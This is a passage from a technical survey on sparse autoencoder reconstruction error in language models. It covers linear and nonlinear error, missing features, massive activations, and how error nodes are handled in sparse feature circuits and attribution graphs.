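The matrix M splits the error into linear error, Mx, which a linear function of the activation can predict, and nonlinear error, ε − Mx. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, nonlinear error remained about the same share of the activations' variance as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. Nearly all the improvement from larger dictionaries came from reducing the linear error. The same pattern held for individual tokens. At other layers the nonlinear error shrank somewhat, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

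Engels and colleagues explain this by supposing that the error has three ingredients:

- features that the dictionary has not learned
- a dense component of the activation that no sparse sum can capture
- mistakes that the SAE makes about features it has learned

They hypothesise that the linear part is mostly unlearned features and dense material, while the nonlinear part is mostly mistakes. To check whether M could separate them, they built artificial activations from SAE reconstructions, whose features they knew exactly. They removed some features from the dictionary, added noise to the activations to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate mistakes. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. The method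 did not work on sums of random vectors, so the reliability of the split depends on how closely SAE features resemble whatever the model uses.

Further experiments on Gemma 2 9B weakly supported the hypothesis. For one layer-20 SAE with 16,000 features, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal in size, and the researchers trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. Another language model wrote an explanation of each new feature from examples and used it to predict where else the feature would be active. Features from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher. Both differences suggest that the linear part contains more unlearned features, but an SAE that leaves 54% of the variance unexplained is weak evidence that the linear part is a sum of sparse features.

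The two parts were much more alike in their effect on the model. Replacing the layer-20 activation with its reconstruction raises the model's next-token loss. Adding back either part of the error reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger reduction for the linear part. So the supposed mistakes also affect the model's predictions. For a circuit graph, it makes little difference whether a common cause consists of missing concepts or of errors in the strengths of known ones.

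One of two attempts to reduce the nonlinear part of the error used gradient pursuit, which keeps the dictionary and the number of active features fixed but searches for a better combination of features on each token. It lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, perhaps because it mainly fixed simple mistakes such as shrinkage. Shrinkage can be a much larger share of the error in other SAEs. In the small networks of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, refitting only the sizes of the activations closed 91.2% of the reconstruction gap for an SAE trained with an activation penalty, and raised the activations by 22.5%. The same refitting changed the activations of a TopK SAE by 0.05%.

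The other attempt was to predict the layer-20 error from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it: the previous residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs. These reconstructions explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error. This modest gain suggests that some later errors may mediate the effects of earlier features, but a regression alone cannot establish this.

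### Features that small dictionaries miss

A more direct way to find missing features is to take them from a larger dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call this SAE stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They add one feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one, along with its activations, and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, the error falls. If the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, the reconstruction includes the same content twice and the error usually rises.

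"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Testing every combination of features would have taken too long, so the paper counts a feature in a larger SAE as missing from a smaller one if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were missing from the smallest. Between SAEs of equal size, only 6% of features lacked a counterpart, so most of the 657 were probably not due to chance differences between training runs.

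One of the missing features responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar features in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The table gives the mean squared error of both SAEs on text where this feature is inactive and where it is active:

| SAE | Feature inactive | Feature active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 features | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 features | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

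Some of the increase occurs even in the SAE that has the feature, so text containing "make sure" seems harder to reconstruct for other reasons too. But the increase is twice as large in the SAE without the feature. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across all 657 features.

Adding all the missing features to the smaller SAE cut its mean squared error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the missing features account for about half of the improvement. The rest came from more specific or more accurate versions of features the smaller SAE already had. This is strong evidence that a small dictionary's error contains recognisable content. If the "make sure" feature affects two later features, a graph built with the smaller SAE will omit a common cause that a graph built with the larger SAE could include.

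Theory gives some idea of which concepts a dictionary will leave out. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses an idealised SAE that minimises the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of its activations. Suppose the part still unexplained on some token has length r, and a spare feature points exactly along it. Giving that feature an activation of a changes the cost from r² to

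(r − a)² + 2λa

The best activation is a = r − λ if r > λ, and zero otherwise. With r = 3 and λ = 1, the activation is 2 and an error of length 1 remains, as in the earlier example of shrinkage. An ideal dictionary trained with this penalty, however many features it has, can therefore leave an error of length λ on a token.

Dorrell also derives conditions on how a missing concept may relate to the dictionary's features. A concept can stay in the error if it varies widely while each of those features is inactive. By contrast, if "labrador" is present only when "dog" is, an optimal dictionary with a dog feature must tilt that feature to absorb some of the labrador direction. The concepts most likely to remain in the error are therefore those that vary independently of the named features, which makes the named features a poor substitute for the error when adjusting for it.

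These conditions apply to a perfectly optimised dictionary, and a real SAE may not meet them. Dorrell found that an SAE trained on web text violated them more as the text became less like its training data. On computer code, the clearest violations in the error involved features that responded to whitespace. The SAE was missing structure there that a dictionary made for code would have captured. A dictionary's error can therefore be much more informative on one set of prompts than on another, even within the same model.

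### Variance and causal influence

How far an error's influence exceeds its share of the variance depends on the weight that later features give it. Let g be the reconstructed part of an activation and e the error, and suppose they are independent, with variances of 0.9 and 0.1. The error then has 10% of the variance. Suppose a later feature computes

d = g + 6e

The variance of d is 0.9 + 36 × 0.1 = 4.5, and the error contributes 3.6 of it. The error accounts for 10% of the activation's variance but 80% of the variance of d, because the later feature gives the error six times the weight and variance depends on the square of the weight.

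In general, if the error has a share p of the variance and a weight w relative to the rest, its share downstream is

pw² / (pw² + 1 − p)

An error with 1% of the variance would need about 10 times the weight of g to account for half of a later feature's variance, while an error with 15% would need only about 2.4 times the weight. When g and e are correlated, part of the downstream variance is common to both, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

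A common way to measure the error's influence is to replace an activation with its reconstruction and see how the model's predictions change. The result depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Gao and colleagues put their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the performance that the model loses when the activation is replaced with zeros. But zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Measured against models trained with less compute, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted performed about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

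Researchers have disputed whether SAE errors are unusually harmful, and the dispute centred on what to compare them with. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2 small's predictions several times as much as random points at the same distance from the true activation, which suggested that something was wrong with SAEs. But random noise is a weak baseline, because it spreads evenly over all directions, including many along which real activations hardly vary and to which later layers may respond weakly.

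Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried a more realistic kind of noise, moving each activation toward another activation, either real or randomly generated with similar statistics. This also subtracts part of the original activation, which is harmful in itself. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by moving the activation along the difference between two other activations. They then repeated Gurnee's comparison on about two million tokens, measuring the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

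The results confirmed that SAE errors do more harm than evenly spread noise, but the fairer comparison closed most of the gap. At layer 6 the two had almost the same effect. Results at other layers varied considerably, so they do not show that the gap vanished everywhere.

The reply shows that SAEs have no special defect, but their errors are still not negligible. Moving an activation along the difference between two activations changes ordinary content, so the error at layer 6 affects the model about as much as ordinary content of the same size. In the notation above, its average weight is near 1 rather than 0. Engels and colleagues likewise found that both parts of the error affect next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size.

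These are averages over many tokens, and they measure the error's effect on the model's final predictions, whereas an edge in a circuit graph describes an effect on a single later feature. The weight on the error could be 6 for one feature and 0 for its neighbour without changing the average much. Even a good estimate of the error's overall influence therefore cannot show that any particular edge is free of omitted-variable bias.

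### Large activations that hide the error

The FVU can also mislead when one very large component dominates the variance. In many language models, a few coordinates take huge values on a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. These "massive activations" are connected with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of ten models, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the activations' variance.

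An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, which makes its overall score look excellent. Let w₁ be the direction's share of the variance, and let FVU₁ and FVU_content be the unexplained fractions along it and outside it. Then

FVU = w₁·FVU₁ + (1 − w₁)·FVU_content

If FVU₁ is close to zero, the reported FVU understates the error in the remaining content by a factor of 1/(1 − w₁). Suppose the dominant direction has 99% of the variance and the SAE misses 30% of the remaining variance. The reported FVU is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the SAE appears to explain 99.7% of the variance. Delisle and Tan measured an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

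Massive activations distort FVU much more for some published SAEs than for others. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 98.8 for Qwen Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so massive activations probably did not distort their results much. Preprocessing explains some of the differences. Qwen Scope's developers excluded extreme activations during training, and its ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan also excluded them from the test. A low FVU is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how they scaled the activations and which tokens they included.

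Massive activations can also lead researchers to choose the wrong nodes for a graph. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's loss rises when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no counterpart in another SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happens because a TopK SAE can build the dominant direction from many different sets of features. Each feature points partly along that direction and partly elsewhere, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel out. Setting one of these features to zero breaks the cancellation. Removing only the part of each feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage in four models. A feature can thus look essential because removing it creates a new error, even if the model doesn't depend on the concept the feature is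 supposed to represent.

Delisle and Tan fixed this by subtracting the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another SAE rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The content error fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%, so most of it remained.

For an existing SAE, they dropped features that pointed noticeably along the dominant direction from the ranking. They then picked five of the top 50 features and tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by patching in their activations from a sentence with a different subject. An attempt counted as a success only if patching from a sentence where a different noun had changed did not change the verb. Correcting the ranking raised the success rate from zero to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B,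 where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, the rate was about 64% with either ranking.

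## Including error nodes in circuits for a whole task

A circuit graph can include the reconstruction error as its own node, so that researchers can measure its effect on the model's output as they would for a feature. Marks and colleagues included error nodes in their method, sparse feature circuits, which produces one graph for a whole task, a set of prompts that call for the same skill. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose a verb that matches its subject.

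### Turning activations into nodes

The researcher first splices the SAEs into the model, replacing each activation x that has an SAE with the sum of its reconstruction and the error ε. The model's output stays the same, but the software that calculates gradients now treats each feature activation and each error as a separate variable, so each can be a node in the circuit. Marks and colleagues did this in Pythia-70M for the token embeddings and for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers.

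A naive gradient calculation gives every feature an effect of zero. Because ε is x minus the reconstruction, raising a feature's activation by 1 adds the feature's direction to the reconstruction and subtracts it from ε, so their sum doesn't change. Marks and colleagues therefore treat ε as a constant when they differentiate with respect to features at the same point, which amounts to freezing the error there. They also let gradients flow from later layers to earlier ones as if the dictionary were absent, so an early feature's effect on the output includes whatever it does by changing the errors at later layers. In the earlier example where the error was a mediator, this would give the total effect of 3.5 instead of the frozen-error effect of 2.

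### Scoring nodes and edges

Each node gets a score for its importance to the task. The score comes from the patching comparison introduced earlier with "The teacher" and "The teachers". If m is the metric, there the preference for "are" over "is", the indirect effect of a node a is the change in m on the first prompt when a takes its value from the second:

IE(a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

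Changing the prompt affects the output through many nodes at once. The indirect effect of a node *a* measures how much of that effect *a* can transmit by itself. For an error node, *a* is the whole error vector.

An exact measurement takes a separate run of the model for each node, which is too slow for a graph of this size. Attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient:

ÎE_atp(a) = ∇ₐm (at a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

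Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every node. Its estimate is exact if m changes linearly with a, but otherwise it can be badly wrong. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1) and patching moves a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is 0.

Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over N points between the two values:

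ÎE_ig(a) = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm (at α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9. In the example, a takes the values 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 1 and zero at the other three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. This takes more computation than attribution patching, partly because nodes at different depths need separate runs. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they chose integrated gradients.

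They average each node's score over all the prompt pairs and keep the node if the absolute value exceeds a threshold. Edges have a threshold too. The score for an edge from u to a later node d estimates how much m would change if u took its patched value but could affect m only through its direct effect on d:

ÎE(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

The second gradient treats all the nodes between u and d as constants. Because d can be an error node, sparse feature circuits have arrows into error nodes as well as out of them.

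Averaging over prompts can hide an important error node. If patching the node pushes the model toward the right verb on half the prompts and away from it on the rest, the average effect is near zero and the threshold removes the node. This can also happen to a feature, but it seems more likely for an error because its direction can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Testing the circuit by ablation

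To test a circuit C, the researcher ablates every node outside it, setting each to its average value at that token position over the dataset. Faithfulness is the share of performance that survives:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average metric for the full model, m(∅) is the average with every node ablated, and m(C) is the average with only the circuit intact. If these are 5, 1 and 4, the faithfulness is 3/4. To measure completeness, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit and calculate the faithfulness of the remaining nodes, so the ideal score is 0. They left the first third of each circuit out of these tests because early layers mostly process particular words, and the test prompts used different words from the prompts used to find the circuit.

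In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement with fewer than 100 nodes. With circuits built from neurons, they needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. For Gemma-2 2B, the numbers were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. But the node counts include error nodes, each of which stands for an entire vector, with 2,304 coordinates in Gemma's residual stream. The researchers thought this biased the comparison against neuron circuits, so they repeated the test with the error nodes removed.

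Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited the performance that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The amount of unexplained variance doesn't account for the difference, as Marks and colleagues' measurements of the Pythia SAEs show:

| SAE location | Variance unexplained | Rise in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
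| Attention outputs | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |

The last column gives the rise when a reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. (The preprint put the errors at 1–15% of the variance, but one attention layer reaches 17% in the published version.) The attention SAEs leave slightly more variance unexplained than the residual-stream SAEs, but on average their errors cause less than a tenth as large a rise. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have written, while an attention output is only one addition to it.

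In the completeness test, ablating only a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance, even when all the errors stayed in place. So the task requires the features, even though they perform it badly without the errors. For example, suppose a later feature becomes active only if its input exceeds 1, and the named features supply 0.8 while the error supplies 0.4. Removing either contribution switches the later feature off. A circuit's faithfulness without error nodes therefore doesn't measure how much its features contribute to performance in the intact model.

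One circuit, small enough to label by hand, handles agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must match "girls". It has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. In Marks and colleagues' diagram, 17 of the nodes are errors, including at least one from the residual stream at every layer. The features have labels such as "plural subjects" and "relative pronouns", but the researchers could sort the error nodes only by their position or by the features around them. They also noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and suggested using that share to measure a dictionary's quality.

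These circuits had a more practical use despite their uninterpreted errors. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the classifier's Pythia circuit irrelevant to profession, set them to zero, and retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data. On a balanced set of biographies, the share of predictions that matched the person's gender fell from 87% to 52%, while accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 93%. If the errors had contained gender information that the classifier could easily use, retraining should have brought the bias back.

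### Larger errors in Gemma

The errors can be much larger on task prompts in Gemma-2 2B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) built feature circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, using residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope. On the task prompts, the SAEs left between 6% (layer 0) and 53% (layer 22) of the variance unexplained.

They did not repeat the error-node ablations. They recorded each error on the original prompt and held it fixed while they removed features. This kept the spliced model's output identical to the original until they removed a feature, but the frozen errors also put part of the original activation back at every layer. Removing a feature could therefore do less damage than it would if the errors changed too.

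Li and Subramani's results do support the concern about averaging. At their main settings, features that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits made up only 17% of the average single-prompt circuit. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left its accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by at least 12, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary by prompt. A graph for the whole task can therefore omit much of what determines a particular answer, in addition to any reconstruction error it leaves out.

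### Faithfulness on individual prompts

A team at AI Safety Camp studied what error nodes do in Gemma-2 2B's circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. They focused on residual-stream errors at the last token before the verb, where the most important errors were. They scored nodes by attribution patching, which agreed closely with exact patching for these errors.

They first found a problem with the faithfulness scores, which they had calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. When the model barely prefers one verb to the other, the denominator is close to zero and the score can be very large. For instance, suppose m(∅) is 0, the full model scores 8 and 0.2 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 4 and 0.6. The faithfulness is 0.5 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, for a mean of 1.75.

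The team therefore kept only prompts on which the full model's score for the correct verb exceeded 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. The mean faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The individual faithfulness scores now formed two groups, because the circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on most of the others.

Marks and colleagues average the metric over prompts before dividing, so their results are not necessarily inflated by the same amount. In the two-prompt example, their formula gives 4.6/8.2, or 0.56. The filter also removes every prompt on which the model was unsure, so the score no longer covers those prompts. Neither kind of average would show that a circuit works on half of the prompts and fails on the rest.

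### Removing errors and restoring features

In the circuit diagram, strong edges connect the last-token error nodes from layer to layer. A named feature for plural subjects appears at layer 18. The team guessed that the earlier errors contained intermediate steps in computing this feature. If so, restoring the feature should undo the damage from removing the errors.

To test this, they set the last-token residual errors to their average values at every layer except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. With the errors still ablated, they then restored selected features to their intact-model values. The single feature did not account for the damage, but restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75 to 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. The intact model has a faithfulness of 1, so this recovered about 71% to 89% of the lost performance.

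This is the most direct evidence so far that reconstruction errors act as a common cause. Restoring features can help only if removing the errors had changed them, and restoring one feature was not enough. The earlier errors must therefore influence several named features at layers 18 and 19, and a graph without error nodes would omit that influence. But the experiment removed errors at many layers together, so it doesn't show how many features the error at any one layer affects.

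The recovery is weaker evidence for the team's explanation. By layer 18, attention has already moved information about the subject to the last token, so restoring features there may give later layers the answer regardless of what the errors had been doing. Some errors might also affect the output without going through these features. The team recognised that a recovery couldn't confirm their hypothesis, although a failure to recover would have refuted its original form.

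Restoring features worked better when the team set the errors to zero instead of to their averages, and faithfulness reached 1.0 with 100 features restored at layers 16 to 19. The team had expected zero to do more harm, since an average is closer to the values that normally occur in the model. Patching the error node at layer 24, unlike patching the others, made the model less likely to choose the right verb. A single account of what error nodes do may therefore not fit all the layers.

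### Window ablations and self-repair

To find out which errors mattered most, the team ablated them in blocks of adjacent layers. Ablating errors in narrow blocks before layer 10 left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1. In the early and middle layers, ablating sets of features with similar attribution scores did less damage, though faithfulness stayed above 0.7 in both cases. The difference grew with eight-layer blocks, where removing errors did considerably more damage than removing features, even features with a larger total attribution score. Errors in layers 11 to 18 mattered most, and ablating them reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. In another test, the team removed errors from progressively more layers, starting with the first. Faithfulness fell gradually, apart from a sharp drop at layer 18, and reached zero only when the block extended into the late layers.

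Early errors may still be important despite the mild effect of the narrow blocks. When a researcher removes one component of a language model, others often change their output and partly compensate, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. Suppose an error normally adds 1 to the model's score, and a later component that normally contributes nothing adds 0.7 when the error is missing. Ablating the error then lowers the score by only 0.3. That is the true effect of the ablation, but it understates what the error contributes in the intact model.

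Self-repair could explain why wide blocks do so much more harm, since they may remove both an error and its backups. But wide blocks also push the activations further from anything the model encountered in training, which may cause damage that has little to do with the information in the errors. An ablation can understate a node's role if the model repairs itself, or overstate it if the ablation disrupts the model in an unnatural way, and the change in faithfulness alone doesn't show which happened.

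In the window tests, replacing errors with zeros did more harm than replacing them with their averages, while for features the choice made little difference. Averages preserve whatever is the same on every prompt, so part of the error is probably constant across the task and useful to the model. This constant part can't confound the edges of a graph restricted to these prompts, but it could in a graph for more varied text. The window result is hard to reconcile with the restoration experiment, in which zeros did less harm than averages.

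### Probing the error for information

A separate part of the project tested what linear probes could read from the error. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from an activation vector. The prompts were statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", and the properties included who was speaking and whether the statement was true. Other probes were trained to predict combinations of two properties, such as whether exactly one of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement is true" held. These were included because a model might represent many such combinations too rarely or too weakly for an SAE to learn, which would leave them in the error.

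Initially, probes trained on the error found the combinations more accurately than probes trained on the reconstruction. But they were also better at finding the simple properties, and they even outperformed probes trained on the full residual stream. The training procedure probably caused this. The probes used the AdamW optimiser with default settings, and the error vectors were only about half as long as the others, which seems to have affected how well the probes trained. When the researcher switched to regularised logistic regression, accuracy rose in every case and the full residual stream gave the best results.

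Probes can extract information about the text from the error, but these experiments give no reason to think that the error is especially useful to probe. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. When the researcher added probe directions to the activations to change whether the model called a statement true, the direction learned from the error worked less well than the others.

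### Four explanations for the damage

Among other explanations, the AI Safety Camp team considered whether removing the errors did so much damage because they contained ordinary features that the dictionaries had not learned. If so, a better dictionary, or one trained on the errors, should find features that matter for agreement. Restoring only the named features should bring a partial recovery, because the missing ones would still affect the output by other routes. The recovery was indeed partial. But the team doubted that about a dozen SAEs in a row would all miss something as common as verb agreement. A commenter in the project's public discussion suggested that this could happen if the missing representations were weak and occupied several dimensions each, because an SAE would have to use several features to represent them for only a small improvement in reconstruction.

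The team preferred an explanation called cross-layer superposition, in which the model builds a feature gradually across several layers. An SAE trained on one layer might miss an unfinished feature and leave it in the error. If so, the errors should act mainly through features that appear once the computation is finished, which fits the recovery at layers 18 and 19. A crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several layers together, should also find features that begin in the earlier layers and match the later ones. The team tried to train crosscoders, but too many of their features never became active, so that second prediction remains untested.

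A third possibility is that the errors contain redundant mechanisms for agreement. The model might have learned these cruder mechanisms early in training and kept them after it developed the ones that the SAEs capture. Removing the errors should then do limited damage, because the main mechanism would survive. A faithfulness of 0.13 counts against this, unless much of the damage came from the ablation making the activations unnatural.

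Those unnatural effects might also explain all of the damage from ablation. Later layers may work properly only when they receive activations similar to those in training, and the error might be needed just to keep activations in that range. If so, an error from another prompt for the same task should work about as well as the original. Patching comes close to testing this. It replaces an error with the one from a prompt whose subject has the opposite number, and this moved the model toward the other prompt's verb. The errors therefore carry information about the particular prompt, although some of the damage from ablation could still come from abnormal activations.

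The commenter proposed splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts. If only the nonlinear part was needed to restore performance, the error was probably just keeping the activations normal, whereas needing the linear part would make missing representations more likely. One of the researchers replied that the patching result was hard to explain if the error only kept activations normal. The commenter agreed that the result weakened that explanation, but thought both causes might contribute and still wanted to see the experiment. Nobody in the discussion reported running it.

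Even a clear result might not settle the question. Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error affect next-token loss, so the nonlinear part may do more than keep activations normal. Shrinkage is also a simpler explanation for prompt-specific information in the error. If an SAE has a feature for plural subjects but activates it too weakly, the missing amount remains in the error. Patching that error would push the model toward a plural verb. If SAEs at successive layers made the same mistake, they would produce a chain of connected error nodes even though no feature was missing from their dictionaries. A researcher could check this by removing from each error only the part along the directions of known singular and plural features, and measuring how much of the drop in faithfulness this reproduces.

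## Including error nodes in attribution graphs for a single prompt

An attribution graph covers a single prompt and uses the reconstruction errors from that prompt, so averaging can't hide an important error node the way it can in a circuit for a whole task. Its edges also add up exactly, unlike the gradient estimates in sparse feature circuits. But its error nodes have no inputs, and the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

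### The local replacement model

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts the output of every MLP in a model, so its predictions can replace the MLPs' outputs when the model runs. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. It is an imperfect copy because errors compound from layer to layer. The researchers tested it on tokens that an 18-layer research model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest CLT, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

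To study one prompt, they build a closer copy, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record:

- the attention patterns, meaning how much each attention head draws from each token position
- the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides activations to control their scale
- the reconstruction error at every MLP layer and token position

The copy uses the recorded attention patterns and denominators as constants. In place of each MLP's output y it uses

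y = ŷ + ε

where ŷ is the CLT's prediction and ε is the recorded error. At layer 10, for instance, ŷ includes contributions from CLT features at that layer and all the layers before it.

On this prompt, every activation in the copy equals the corresponding activation in the original. This match is not evidence that the features explain the model, because it would hold for any dictionary, however bad. If a transcoder always predicted zero, ε would be the entire MLP output and the copy would still match.

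The match also doesn't extend to other prompts, which would produce different errors, attention patterns and denominators. Even on the same prompt, it can fail once a researcher changes a feature. Suppose an MLP computes x² and the transcoder predicts 1.5x. At x = 1, the true output is 1 and the prediction is 1.5, so the error is −0.5. If x rises to 1.1, the original gives 1.21, but the copy gives 1.65 − 0.5 = 1.15 because it still uses the old error instead of the new one, −0.44.

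Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The comparison is slightly generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, and here the slopes are 2 and 1.5. Intervention experiments can measure how much such mismatches affect real models.

### Edges that add up

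An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: active features, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and outputs. The outputs are the scores, or logits, of the most likely next tokens. Each MLP layer has one error node per token position. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a 12-token prompt produces 204 error nodes. It also produces roughly 1,000 active features.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

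edge(s → t) = aₛ · Σ_ℓ (dₛ,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ wₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ,ℓ is the vector that the source writes to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and wₜ is the target's encoder direction. The sum runs from the source's layer up to, but not including, the target's. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a vector written at layer ℓ and the source's token position reaches the place where the target reads.

J_ℓ is a sum over all routes between those two places. At each layer, a route can stay in the residual stream, which carries the vector forward unchanged, or go through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by its recorded attention weight and its fixed matrix. The frozen denominators apply wherever a head or the target reads from the residual stream. No route goes through an MLP, because features and errors have replaced the MLPs.

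For an error node, the formula in the appendix to Ameisen and colleagues' paper is simpler:

edge(ε → t) = εᵀ J wₜ

The formula for error nodes has no sum over layers, because each error belongs to a single layer, and no activation term, because ε already has its full size. Embeddings use the same formula, with the embedding vector in place of ε. When the target is an output token instead of a feature, wₜ is the direction that raises that token's score. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) subtracts the average of these directions over the vocabulary, so that an edge measures support for one token relative to the rest.

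For example, let the error be ε = (1, 2) and the target's encoder direction be wₜ = (3, −1). If the target is at the same token position and the error reaches it only through the residual stream, the edge is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. Suppose a second target with the same encoder direction is at a later position, and a single head connects the two positions, with an attention weight of 0.5 and a matrix that swaps the two coordinates. The error arrives as (1, 0.5), so the edge is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The graph therefore has a separate value for the error's effect on each target, and a graph of features alone would omit both values.

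The method freezes every nonlinear operation between one feature and the next, so the edges into a target feature add up to its total input, apart from constant biases. One backward pass from the target computes all of these edges. Like other gradients, they don't have the confounding that biases regression slopes.

### Where an explanation stops

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The backward pass stops at each MLP's output because the transcoder's features are supposed to account for that output. The error is the part they don't account for, and explaining it would require tracing the MLP's own nonlinear computation. Marks and colleagues trace that computation with gradients, so their graphs have edges into the error nodes, but those edges are only estimates.

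To find out why a feature was active, a researcher follows its strongest incoming edges back to earlier features, then does the same for those features. Ideally, each chain ends at a token embedding, which corresponds to a word of the prompt, but a chain can also end at an error node, a vector that nobody can interpret and whose causes the graph doesn't include.

This can understate the effect of earlier features. In the earlier example of an error as a mediator, A = 2f + 3e and e = 0.5f + u. On a prompt where f is 2 and u is 1, e is 2 and A is 10. The attribution graph has an edge of 4 from f to A and an edge of 6 from e to A. Both values are correct as direct effects, but half of e came from f, so f contributed 7 of the 10 in total.

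Errors at different layers can also look unrelated when they aren't. In the earlier coffee-shop example, the graph would include the embeddings of the words in the shop's name, but no arrows from them to the errors they affect. The set of nodes is causally sufficient because the embeddings determine everything else in the model, but some of the arrows between the nodes are missing. Anyone who reads the error nodes as independent causes would wrongly expect that changing one would not affect the others.

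### Influence and two scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on error with scores that count indirect effects as well as direct ones. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The resulting matrix A has an entry for each target and source. The entries of A² cover paths of two edges, those of A³ cover paths of three, and so on. Adding them gives the influence matrix:

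B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. An entry of B is the total strength of all the paths from a source to a target, and the strength of a path is the product of its edges. If the graph has several outputs, a node's influence is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

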